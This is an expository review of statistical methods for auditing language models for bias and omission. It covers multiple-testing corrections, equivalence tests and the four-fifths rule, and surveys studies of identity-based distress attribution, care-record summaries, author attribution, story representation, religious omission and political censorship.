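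In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used pairing and resampling to audit how models respond to people in distress. They took social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight" at the start, and gave each version to six models. The added sentences covered nine marginalised identities and four majority ones. The study mainly tested whether a model blamed the writer's distress on the identity when the post gave no reason to. For example, when a post began with "I'm White", the answer listed "financial worries" among the writer's problems, but when it began with "I'm an immigrant", the answer listed "your immigration status".

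Each model wrote 5,886 answers to marginalised identities and 2,616 to majority ones across the 654 Reddit posts. For each post, Goel and colleagues averaged the outcome over the nine marginalised identities and over the four majority ones, and took the difference. They ran paired t-tests on these differences and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole posts, rather than treating the 8,502 answers as independent observations.

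Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed distress to the identity in 4.6% of answers when the identity was marginalised and 0.5% when it was a majority one. On 500 posts from a second collection, the rates were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same rates. Three other models had smaller gaps in the same direction, of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity. These rates are averages across identities, which differed widely. On the Reddit posts, Gemini attributed distress to being an immigrant in 14.4% of answers and to being Muslim in 1.1%.

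The method handles clustering well, but the study does not measure how much answers vary when users ask again, because the models always chose the most likely token. The grader, GPT-5-nano, could see which identity the writer had disclosed. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 49, though the grader flagged 1.7% of Gemini's answers to Reddit posts with no disclosed identity. Grading errors might explain gaps of a point or less, but probably not a gap of 8 points. The effect nearly disappeared when the prompt included guidelines written with a clinician, with attributions across all six models falling to 0.3% on the Reddit posts and 0.8% on the second collection. Those answers mentioned identity less often in general, so the guidelines may also have removed some helpful references.

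### Testing many features at once

Auditors usually compare more than one feature of the answers. Suppose an auditor compares 200 features, such as particular facts, adjectives and refusals, and calls a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Even if the model treats the groups identically, about 10 of the 200 tests will come out significant by chance. An auditor who reports only those 10 will appear to have found a pattern.

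The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. To apply it, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/200, the second with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

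The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/200, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/200 and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that passes its threshold and reports that difference along with all those that have smaller p-values. The table shows how the methods treat the seven smallest p-values in an invented set of 200. None of the other 193 passes any threshold.

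| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000020 | 0.000250 | 0.00025 | all three |
| 2 | 0.000200 | 0.000251 | 0.00050 | all three |
| 3 | 0.000252 | 0.000253 | 0.00075 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.000900 | 0.000254 | 0.00100 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.001300 | 0.000255 | 0.00125 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.001400 | 0.000256 | 0.00150 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
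| 7 | 0.004000 | 0.000258 | 0.00175 | none |

The fifth feature misses its own threshold but is accepted because the sixth passes. Holm never accepts fewer features than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Holm suits an audit whose individual findings could lead to an accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search that the auditor will follow up with new data. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

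Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19% of runs, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. In the comparison of six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. Goel and colleagues applied the Holm correction across all 36 tests in their main comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues used Bonferroni across all the attributes they tested in each automated search, with additional rules for stopping early. Their p-value for religion in loan decisions, just under one in a million, would remain significant after correction for 50,000 tests.

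No correction for multiple testing works if the auditor leaves out the tests that failed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which tests belong together and disclosing every prompt variant the researchers tried and abandoned.

An auditor can also test whether there are more significant results than chance would plausibly produce. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), an audit of models that make predictions about judicial cases, did this for each model. If 25 of 200 independent features were significant at the 5% level, chance would be a poor explanation, because an unbiased model would produce 25 or more in fewer than one in ten thousand audits. This would not show which of the 25 differences are real. Features of text are also often related; for example, an answer that mentions volunteering is more likely to mention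 charity. Related features make it more common for many false alarms to occur together.

### Significance, importance and the four-fifths rule

With enough answers, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. At 100,000 independent answers per group, a difference between 60% and 59.5% gives a p-value of about 0.02, although few readers would care about half a percentage point. The auditor therefore has to report an effect size, such as the gap between the two rates or their ratio. For rates of 60% and 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

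The four-fifths rule is a well-known benchmark for this ratio in American employment practice. Regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hired 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the ratio would be 0.75, which is below 0.8. The employer might then have to show that the selection method was related to the job.

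The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its official standing is now weakening. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with federal employment law, and the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared.

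The four-fifths rule transfers poorly to text. A hiring decision has one obvious favourable outcome, whereas an auditor of text can count either mentions or omissions. If a model mentions a fact in 95% of answers about A and 80% of answers about B, the ratio of mentions is 0.84, which passes even though the model omits the fact four times as often for B. The rule can also flag small differences in rare content. Mention rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, which fails, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

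A job is also valuable in itself, while the value of a mention depends on the fact mentioned and the rest of the answer. A model could mention volunteering less often for group B and some equally favourable fact more often. An employer makes one kind of decision about each applicant, but a text has thousands of countable features, and the ratios for some of them will fall below 0.8 by chance. The ratio of 0.75 is a useful description, but the 0.8 threshold has no special meaning for a mention rate.

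### Showing that treatment is equal

Suppose another model mentions the fact in 53% of 400 answers about A and 52% of 400 answers about B. The p-value is about 0.8, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points higher for B to 8 points higher for A. The audit found no significant difference, but it could have missed a fairly large one.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the groups are treated alike. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, say 5 points. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The auditor tests each direction separately and concludes that the groups are treated equivalently only if both tests reject. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each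 test is one-sided with a 5% threshold.

For the model with 53% and 52%, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +7 points, so the model fails the equivalence test. No model could pass at these rates with 400 answers per group, because the interval extends nearly 6 points either side of the observed gap and the margin is only 5. To have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true gap is zero, an auditor needs about 1,700 independent answers per group. A model can also pass with a statistically significant gap. With 10,000 answers per group, 53% against 51% gives a p-value of about 0.005, but the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which is within the margin.

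The audit by Goel and colleagues shows why the margin matters. They report that each model recognised suicide risk and provided crisis resources at rates that differed by less than 2 points between marginalised and majority identities, and they describe safety behaviour as largely independent of identity. They did not run an equivalence test, which would have required them to decide in advance how many suicidal writers out of a hundred could miss a crisis line because of their identity before the difference counted. A margin of 5 points might be reasonable for mentions of volunteering, but it would be hard to defend for a crisis line.

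## Omissions about social groups

Audits of how models write about social groups have measured omissions against source texts, population figures, readers' expectations and the model's own knowledge. Audits of political answers also compare models with one another. Each standard rests on a different assumption.

### Source text: summaries of care records

When a model summarises a document, the auditor can find every omitted fact in the original. If the auditor swaps the group in the document and the model summarises both versions, the same facts are available for both groups. The swap would not reveal bias in the document itself. If social workers had recorded women's illnesses in less detail than men's, a summariser that treated every document alike would pass the difference on.

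Rickman's audit used this design on care records from a London local authority, which described the needs of older people between 2010 and 2020. Rickman took assessments of at least 200 words and removed near-duplicates, texts too long for the available hardware, and texts that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were swapped, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and wrote a gender-swapped copy of each text. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

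Four models summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Gemma were small open models that Meta and Google released in 2024, and BART and T5 were older models from the same companies, included as benchmarks. Each model wrote summaries under six length limits, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Rickman first compared the tone of the summaries, using the two sentiment tools that had passed the swap test. The tools' scores barely correlated. For BART's summaries, one tool gave more favourable scores to men and the other to women. For Gemma's, both gave more favourable scores to women, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. These scores suggested that Gemma's summaries depended on gender, but did not show how the summaries differed.

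Counting words was more informative. The table shows how often Gemma and Llama 3 used terms from four themes. The p-values come from chi-squared tests and are corrected for the number of tests.

| Model | Theme | Women | Men | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 0.001 |
| Gemma | Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 0.008 |
| Gemma | Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 0.013 |
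| Gemma | Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | Physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | Mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | Physical appearance | 1,854 | 1,844 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | Subjective language | 14,958 | 14,767 | 0.61 |

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, averaging about 3.9 physical-health terms per summary for women and 4.1 for men. That is one extra term for men in every five or six summaries, which no reader of a single summary would notice. The p-values are approximate because the tests treat every word as an independent observation, although the six summaries of each record share much of their content. Rickman did not run an equivalence test for Llama 3, but its physical-health counts differed by only 0.6% between genders.

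Rickman used a stricter rule for individual words, counting a word as different only if it passed both a chi-squared test and a regression that compared its use within each record. No word passed for Llama 3, but dozens did for Gemma. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men, because it more often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man.

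In one pair of summaries, the man's mentions a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's refers only to her "current situation" and "healthcare needs". In another, the man is described as an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the matching woman is described as independent "despite her limitations".

If a fracture appears only in the man's summary, the model either omitted it for the woman or invented it for the man. To find inventions, Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and checked whether each one also appeared in the source. The four models invented a term 18 times, 11 for women and 7 for men, out of about 1.6 million possible cases (54 terms in each of 29,616 summaries). So few invented terms cannot explain a gap of 674 physical-health terms in Gemma's summaries alone, so the gap consists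 mainly of omissions. The search would not have caught inventions outside the 54 terms.

Some of the most worrying differences were not statistically significant. In one woman's summary, BART added a sentence about her "unwise decisions" over her care that was missing from the man's summary. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is not significant, but one such sentence could affect how a social worker sees a case.

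The audit covers short texts from one authority, and its models are more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about the products that care services use today. The models sampled their answers, so a second run would give different counts. But when Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic notes, Gemma again mentioned health more for men and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. The audit did not test whether the summaries would change anyone's care.

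### Source text: authors of quotations

A model can also leave out a person altogether. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models credit quotations to their authors equally often across race and gender. Models recognise famous authors more easily, and in the initial collection of quotations, white men typically had about three times as many Google results as Black women. The researchers therefore matched authors in sets of four (a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman) with similar numbers of results, which gave 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A second collection matched white, Black, Asian and Latino authors in the same way.

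The main prompt did not ask for the author. It asked the model to summarise briefly the context in which the quotation was written, and a standing instruction limited the answer to one sentence. Berman and colleagues call a failure to name the author "suppression" and measure it in two ways:

omission suppression = P(no author named | quotation alone)

evidence-conditioned suppression = P(correct author not named | quotation and its author supplied).

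For the second measure, the prompt also contained five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question. This measure counts wrong names as well as missing ones, so it does not measure omission alone. The table shows the results for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Quotation alone: white men | Quotation alone: Black women | Author supplied: white men | Author supplied: Black women |
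|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5 | 27.6% | 43.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 54.4% | 71.2% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

Given only the quotation, all 11 models omitted the author's name least often when the author was a white man. On average, the omission rate was about 10 percentage points higher for white women and Black men, and about 15 points higher for Black women. But these rates combine cases where a model could identify the author but didn't with cases where it could not. Even when the researchers asked directly for the author, the best models were right only about a quarter of the time, and they were right more often for white men.

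Supplying the author removed most of this ambiguity and most of the gap. The average difference between white men and Black women fell to about 4 points, much of it from Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B. White men did significantly better than all three other groups in only three of the 11 models. Racial gaps appeared in more models in the second collection, where white authors did significantly better than all three other groups in six models. Llama-4 Maverick failed to name the correct author for 17.6% of quotations by white authors and 31.6% of those by Latino authors. GPT-5.1, which was tested on a smaller sample, failed for 4.2% of quotations by white authors and 12.1% of those by Asian authors.

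When the author's name was supplied, the models gave nearly perfect answers both to a direct question and to the original prompt with "mentioning the author if relevant" added. The remaining gap therefore came from what the models included by default, not from an inability to find the name.

Familiarity might still explain part of the gap. Models may be more likely to repeat a name they already associate with a quotation, and the number of Google results for a name doesn't measure that association. For 3,188 of the quotations, Berman and colleagues searched for the author's name together with the exact words. The average number of results was similar for all four groups, so differences in online attribution are unlikely to be the main cause.

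A one-sentence answer about context may reasonably leave out the author, even when the supplied text shows that the model could have named them. Berman and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their standard is that the choice should not depend on the author's race or gender, so applying it requires comparing groups as well as comparing each answer with a source.

### Population figures

An invented story has no source text to compare it with, so Shieh, Vassel and colleagues used the US census as a baseline in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*. They published a first version of the work as *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts, such as one for a story about "an American student who excels in science class", did not specify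 the characters' race or gender.

To measure omission, they calculated a representation ratio for each group:

R = p / p*,

where p is the group's share of the characters and p* is its share of the comparison population. A ratio of 1 means that the group appears as often as its share of the population would suggest. A group that makes up 20% of the population and 9% of the characters has a ratio of 0.45.

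Across stories about school, work and relationships, the median ratio for white characters was between 1.25 and 1.34. For other racial groups, the medians ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in workplace stories. The ratio was 0.10 for non-binary characters, and between 0.04 and 0.28 for couples other than a man and a woman. The medians below 1 correspond to underrepresentation by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 25. The paper's headline figure of "hundreds to thousands of times" also covers characters' roles, which produce the largest ratios.

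Few stories state a character's race, so Shieh and colleagues estimated it from first names. Each character contributes a fraction to each group:

p(race) = average over all characters of P(race | first name).

In the name data, 88% of people called John are white, so each John counts as 0.88 of a white character. For most groups, these fractions come from Florida's voter register, which is about 64% white, compared with 59% in the census. A model that drew names at random from the register would therefore have a ratio of about 1.08 for white characters. The measured ratios are clearly higher, but the choice of data explains a little of their excess above 1.

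Repetition of names may explain more of it. The name Sarah appeared 11,699 times in the 75,000 school stories that had no difference in power between characters. A model that always chose the most common name in a country would greatly over-represent the largest group, even if it had no preference between groups. The ratio does not distinguish this lack of variety from a tendency to avoid particular groups. Readers would see the same characters in either case, but the two problems might need different remedies.

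A balanced ratio could also hide an imbalance in roles. Shieh and colleagues gave the models other prompts in which one character had more power than another, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. In the school stories, Maria appeared 13,580 times as the struggling student and 364 times as the star. An auditor who only counted Latino names might judge these stories favorable to Latinos, so the researchers also calculated a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones.

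Census shares are a debatable standard for fiction. In their favour, they are public, a developer cannot adjust them to suit its model, and the prompts asked for Americans. Models also write so many stories that their habits could influence readers' ideas of who a typical student or doctor is. But a writer has no duty to sample from the population, and a single story with one character cannot represent it. Schoolchildren and doctors also differ from the whole population in their ethnic mix, so a model could match the actual make-up of a profession and still fail against the census. Other possible standards are stories that people wrote from the same prompts and an equal split between groups. Steen and Markert's work on news summaries shows how much the choice of standard can matter.

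Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* that relying only on real data may amplify society's biases. A model that gave invented people the incomes typical of their race would match population figures, but it would also present an existing inequality as a fact about each group.

Their results also show that the direction of a bias can depend strongly on the task. They asked four models to write profiles of people that included politics, religion and sexual orientation. When a first name was the only clue to a person's gender, ethnicity or age, all four models made most of the people gay, lesbian or bisexual. For Hispanic names, none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 50 profiles described a heterosexual person. In the love stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, by contrast, fewer than 3% of couples were anything other than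 a man and a woman. The profiles came from different, newer models, but the task may matter as much. A profile with a line for sexual orientation draws attention to that attribute, whereas a story about two romantic partners lets the model default to the most common kind of couple. Neither result supports a general claim that language models omit or over-represent sexual minorities.

Language models have over-represented large groups in stories about Indians as well as Americans. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared more than 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about weddings and other life events in India with the Indian census. Dominant religious and caste groups appeared far more often than their population shares would suggest, even when the prompts encouraged diversity.

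### Readers' expectations

Suppose a user asks how to cope with a death in the family, and the answer recommends friends and a counsellor but not prayer or a priest. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would expect, because no source text or census figure can determine whether the answer should have mentioned religion. They define "omissive bias" as a systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective.

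The researchers asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage, honesty and the meaning of life. None of the questions asked about religion. Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest came from the researchers and their partners in faith communities. The researchers then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each answer mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, only 8.4% of answers contained at least one such mention.

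For the comparison, 1,125 American adults each read ten questions and rated how strongly they would expect an answer to mention religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Their average rating was around 3 ("maybe"). Religious people gave higher ratings, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. This selection can produce a large gap even if models are much closer to people's expectations on the full set. An earlier filter also favored a larger gap, because the researchers had told a language model to keep only questions to which a strong answer "would likely be incomplete if it ignored religion". The figure of 8.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models mention religion in personal advice generally.

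Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' scores was only 0.26, so the models were only slightly more likely to bring up religion when people expected it. This result is more useful because the final selection of 150 questions does not affect it, though the earlier filter still might.

Even on a neutral set of questions, the size of the gap would be hard to measure because, as Wingate and colleagues acknowledge, the survey measured expectations and the test measured behaviour. A rating of "maybe" does not mean that half of all answers should mention religion. The survey also asked about a conversation between "two ordinary people", who may talk about religion differently than a person and an AI system would.

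People may also expect an answer to mention something without thinking the answer is worse for leaving it out. For the question "How old is the universe?", people's expectation of a religious reference averaged 0.65 on a scale reduced to 0 and 1. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the evidence, and the paper presents this as an example of a missing religious perspective. Many readers, including religious ones, would consider the answer complete.

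The grading also needs further checking. One answer given as an example of a response without religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which arguably meets the test's low threshold for mentioning religion. The researchers leave the reliability of their grader to future work, and each model answered each question only once. The paper is also inconsistent about which subjects prompt models to mention religion. In one section, scores are higher for grief than for meaning and purpose, but according to the abstract and discussion, models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for grief. The conclusion that models treat religion as philosophy and not as practical help is therefore unreliable.

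The study provides evidence that models rarely bring up religion on these questions, but not that every answer should mention it. Wingate and colleagues do not interpret the results as hostility to religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), they want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that a user wants them. Researchers could test whether a religious suggestion helps by showing people answers with and without one and asking which they found more helpful.

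This standard has a further weakness when the omission concerns a group of people, because readers' expectations may reflect prejudice. If readers had a low opinion of group B, they might expect descriptions of the group to mention volunteering less often, and a model with a 15-point gap could match their expectations.

### Knowledge the model has but does not volunteer

A model may omit a fact because it lacks the information or because it has the information but does not use it. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They used a yes-or-no question to test whether the model could confirm a fact, and an open question in a separate conversation to test whether the same fact affected a longer answer. This comparison assumes that a fact the model can confirm belongs in the open answer.

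The study covered nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, whose relatives in Thailand are known as Akha. The researchers looked for "identity ossification", their term for answers that reduce a community spread across several countries to a minority within one. In one case, a model's answer confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but its long description of that culture denied any connection across the border.

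GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each answered 11 open questions about each community in English and in Chinese, which gave 396 answers. Claude scored the answers from 4 to 12 for how well they represented identity and culture across borders. To check the scores, nine people with community ties and training in ethnology rated 144 of them. Their ratings agreed fairly well with Claude's, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

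The researchers also identified five recurring kinds of ossification, such as mentioning ties across the border only as a side issue or replacing cultural content with government policy. At least one occurred in 32.8% of answers. The share was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese, and both models did worse in Chinese. All nine communities have an official category in China's system of ethnic classification, which gives a model answering in Chinese a ready-made national description, so language alone may not be the cause. Some of these answers also contain false claims or irrelevant policy language, so the percentages do not measure only omissions.

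If missing knowledge were the main problem, answers should score higher when the model can confirm the underlying fact. The average score was 8.50 for the 316 answers where the model got the yes-or-no question right and 8.35 for the 80 where it got it wrong, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.70). In a second test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different grader gave slightly lower scores when the model had confirmed the fact (8.45 compared with 8.79), but this difference was not significant either.

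The lack of a significant difference does not show that knowledge is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues did not test for equivalence, and their measure of knowledge was noisy. When they repeated each yes-or-no question three times, the answers agreed in 83.6% of cases overall and in only 71.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. A model can also guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. Such errors make the two sets of answers more alike and could hide a real effect.

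The answers were not independent either. Both models answered the same questions in both languages, so a question that invited a narrow answer could lower four scores at once, and the 11 questions about each community were related. The researchers therefore treat their p-values as approximate. The 396 answers also cover only nine communities, all in one region, which is a small basis for general claims about communities that live across borders.

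The study supports the more limited conclusion that models sometimes leave out or contradict a fact that they confirm when asked directly, so a test of factual knowledge cannot replace a test of answers to open questions. Whether an answer should have included the fact depends on the question. Some of the open questions were about continuity across the border, and leaving it out of those answers is a serious fault, but others asked for basic information about the community, and a short answer to those might reasonably concentrate on one country.

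An auditor could apply the same check to the comparison of groups A and B by repeatedly asking the model, in separate conversations, whether each group has a high rate of volunteering. If the model answered yes equally often for both groups, a lack of knowledge would be unlikely to explain the mention rates of 60% and 45%. If it answered yes less often for group B, missing knowledge might explain some of the gap.

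## Omission of political information

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call it hard censorship when a model refuses to answer a question about a politician, and soft censorship when it answers but silently leaves out information, such as an accusation of war crimes. Soft censorship is harder for users to notice because the answer looks complete. The researchers use "censorship" without implying that anyone intended it.

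Refusals can be divided into three kinds. An error refusal is an error message in place of an answer, a canned refusal is a fixed text given in reply to many different questions, and a generated refusal is one the model writes for the particular question. Error and canned refusals suggest that a separate filter checks questions or answers against the provider's rules. Generated refusals more probably come from the model's own training, and some are harmless because the model may not know who the person in the question is.

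Audits of political omission have compared a model's answers with those of other models, with its own answers in another script, with its written reasoning, and with its answers about other countries. The even-handedness tests described earlier instead compare two sides of a domestic debate.

### Agreement among models

Noels and colleagues used an existing collection of answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about [Person X]". The models came from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers kept the 156,486 answers on 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. These answers were in the six official languages of the United Nations.

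A language model first compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. It labelled 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as descriptions that did not match the person. The researchers excluded both groups from the search for omissions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then checked each remaining answer against 17 UN development goals, 28 human rights and 14 international crimes. For each goal or right, it recorded whether the answer portrayed the person as advancing it, harming it, both or neither. For each crime, the options were fighting it, committing it, both or neither.

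Finally, the researchers compared the models and counted an omission whenever a model's description of a person left out a contribution or violation that at least 80% of the models with a valid description of that person reported. In the English answers, for example, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 people born in developed countries outside the United States. GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of these people.

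Models often refused more when asked about people from their developers' own countries. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China, but they refused most often in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often than the other Western models, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries.

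Some of these refusals look political, such as DeepSeek's reply about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." But the grader also counted replies that don't look political, such as Gemini's reply that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out agreed facts about them, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed these omissions. Across all regions, Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude tended to have the highest omission rates. They also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,000 and 1,160 tokens, compared with nearly 2,900 for DeepSeek. Noels and colleagues did not adjust for length, so Claude's high rate may be due to its short answers.

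A high omission rate can also have a non-political cause. In Spanish, Llama 3.2 omitted agreed harms to the development goals for between 20% and 55% of people, depending on where they were born, and agreed contributions for between 27% and 56%. A model that omits both harms and contributions in every region probably has a general problem in that language.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss omissions that models share. If every model leaves out a fact, there is no agreement from which to detect the omission. The same can happen when only a few models leave it out. Suppose all 14 models describe a person and three leave out the same accusation. Agreement is then 11/14, or 79%, which is just below the threshold, so the method records no omission. The panel contains exactly three Chinese models, so the method would miss an accusation that only those three left out.

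This may have affected the results for China. The English answers agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born there (16%), compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries (25%). Shared omissions could explain the lower figure, but there may also have been fewer accusations to report. With only nine people, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The researchers warn that the mostly Western panel may instead exaggerate the omissions of non-Western models.

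The 80% rule also makes the method unsuitable for facts that models mention only some of the time. Suppose each of 14 models independently mentions volunteering in 60% of its answers about group A and 45% of its answers about group B. Agreement would reach 80% about 4% of the time for group A and 0.2% of the time for group B. The method would therefore record fewer omissions for group B, even though the models mention volunteering less often for that group. Using a checklist of expected facts, such as one drawn from an encyclopedia, would avoid this problem.

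### The same question in two scripts

An auditor can also ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. Translation usually changes more than the language, but a Chinese sentence can keep the same words and grammar in both Simplified and Traditional characters. People in mainland China write mainly in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong write mainly in Traditional ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) used the two scripts to test whether models have absorbed the effects of mainland censorship from their training text.

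In one study, researchers asked seven Western models to "Tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects: 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners and 65 subjects chosen by hand. As a control, they also asked about 491 ordinary nouns. Each model received every prompt ten times in Simplified Chinese and ten times in Traditional Chinese. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs described their language, festivals and dancing, and ended with a remark about "some tense relations" with Han people. The Traditional answer was mostly about surveillance, camps and forced assimilation.

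The researchers compared the two sets of answers on four measures:

- how often the model refused;
- how opinionated the answers were, meaning the sum of their positive and negative sentiment scores;
- how often a classifier judged an answer to resemble censored text;
- how closely the answers associated the subjects with positive and negative adjectives, according to word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used).

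A classifier was trained to distinguish articles in Baidu's online encyclopedia, which must follow Chinese censorship rules, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. On news articles outside its training data, it labelled 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

The table counts the models with a statistically significant difference between the scripts when the prompts were in Chinese.

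| Measure | Models that differed on sensitive subjects (of 7) | Of these, models that also differed on ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 |
| Opinionated wording | 4 | 2 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 1 |
| Association with adjectives | 3 | 2 |

Of the 28 tests on sensitive subjects, 17 were significant, compared with 8 of the 28 on ordinary nouns. Chance would produce only one or two in each set, so the scripts differ even on ordinary nouns, where censorship is an unlikely cause. The amount of training text in each script, or cultural differences between the places that use them, might explain those differences. The larger number for sensitive subjects is evidence that censorship contributes, though the control set was smaller and so less likely to reveal a difference.

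The differences did not all go in the predicted direction. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in refusals as evidence of censorship bias whichever script had more. Four of the six models with a significant difference refused more often in Traditional Chinese, and all seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified. The classifier results for both Claude models were the opposite of the prediction, with almost none of their Simplified answers resembling censored text but a substantial share of their Traditional answers doing so. GPT-4o fitted the prediction best, with differences in the expected direction on all four measures. The four measures are indirect evidence of omission because none of them tests whether a particular fact is missing.

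To see whether censored writing could have reached the models, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. It contained pages from 325 of the 326 government, state-media and similar websites they looked for. Developers therefore have access to such text, but the search does not show how much of it any model learned from or whether a developer filtered it out.

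*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open model's answers about Chinese leaders and political institutions more positive. This is stronger evidence that training text can cause such a shift, but the experiment does not measure how much of the shift in commercial models comes from training text.

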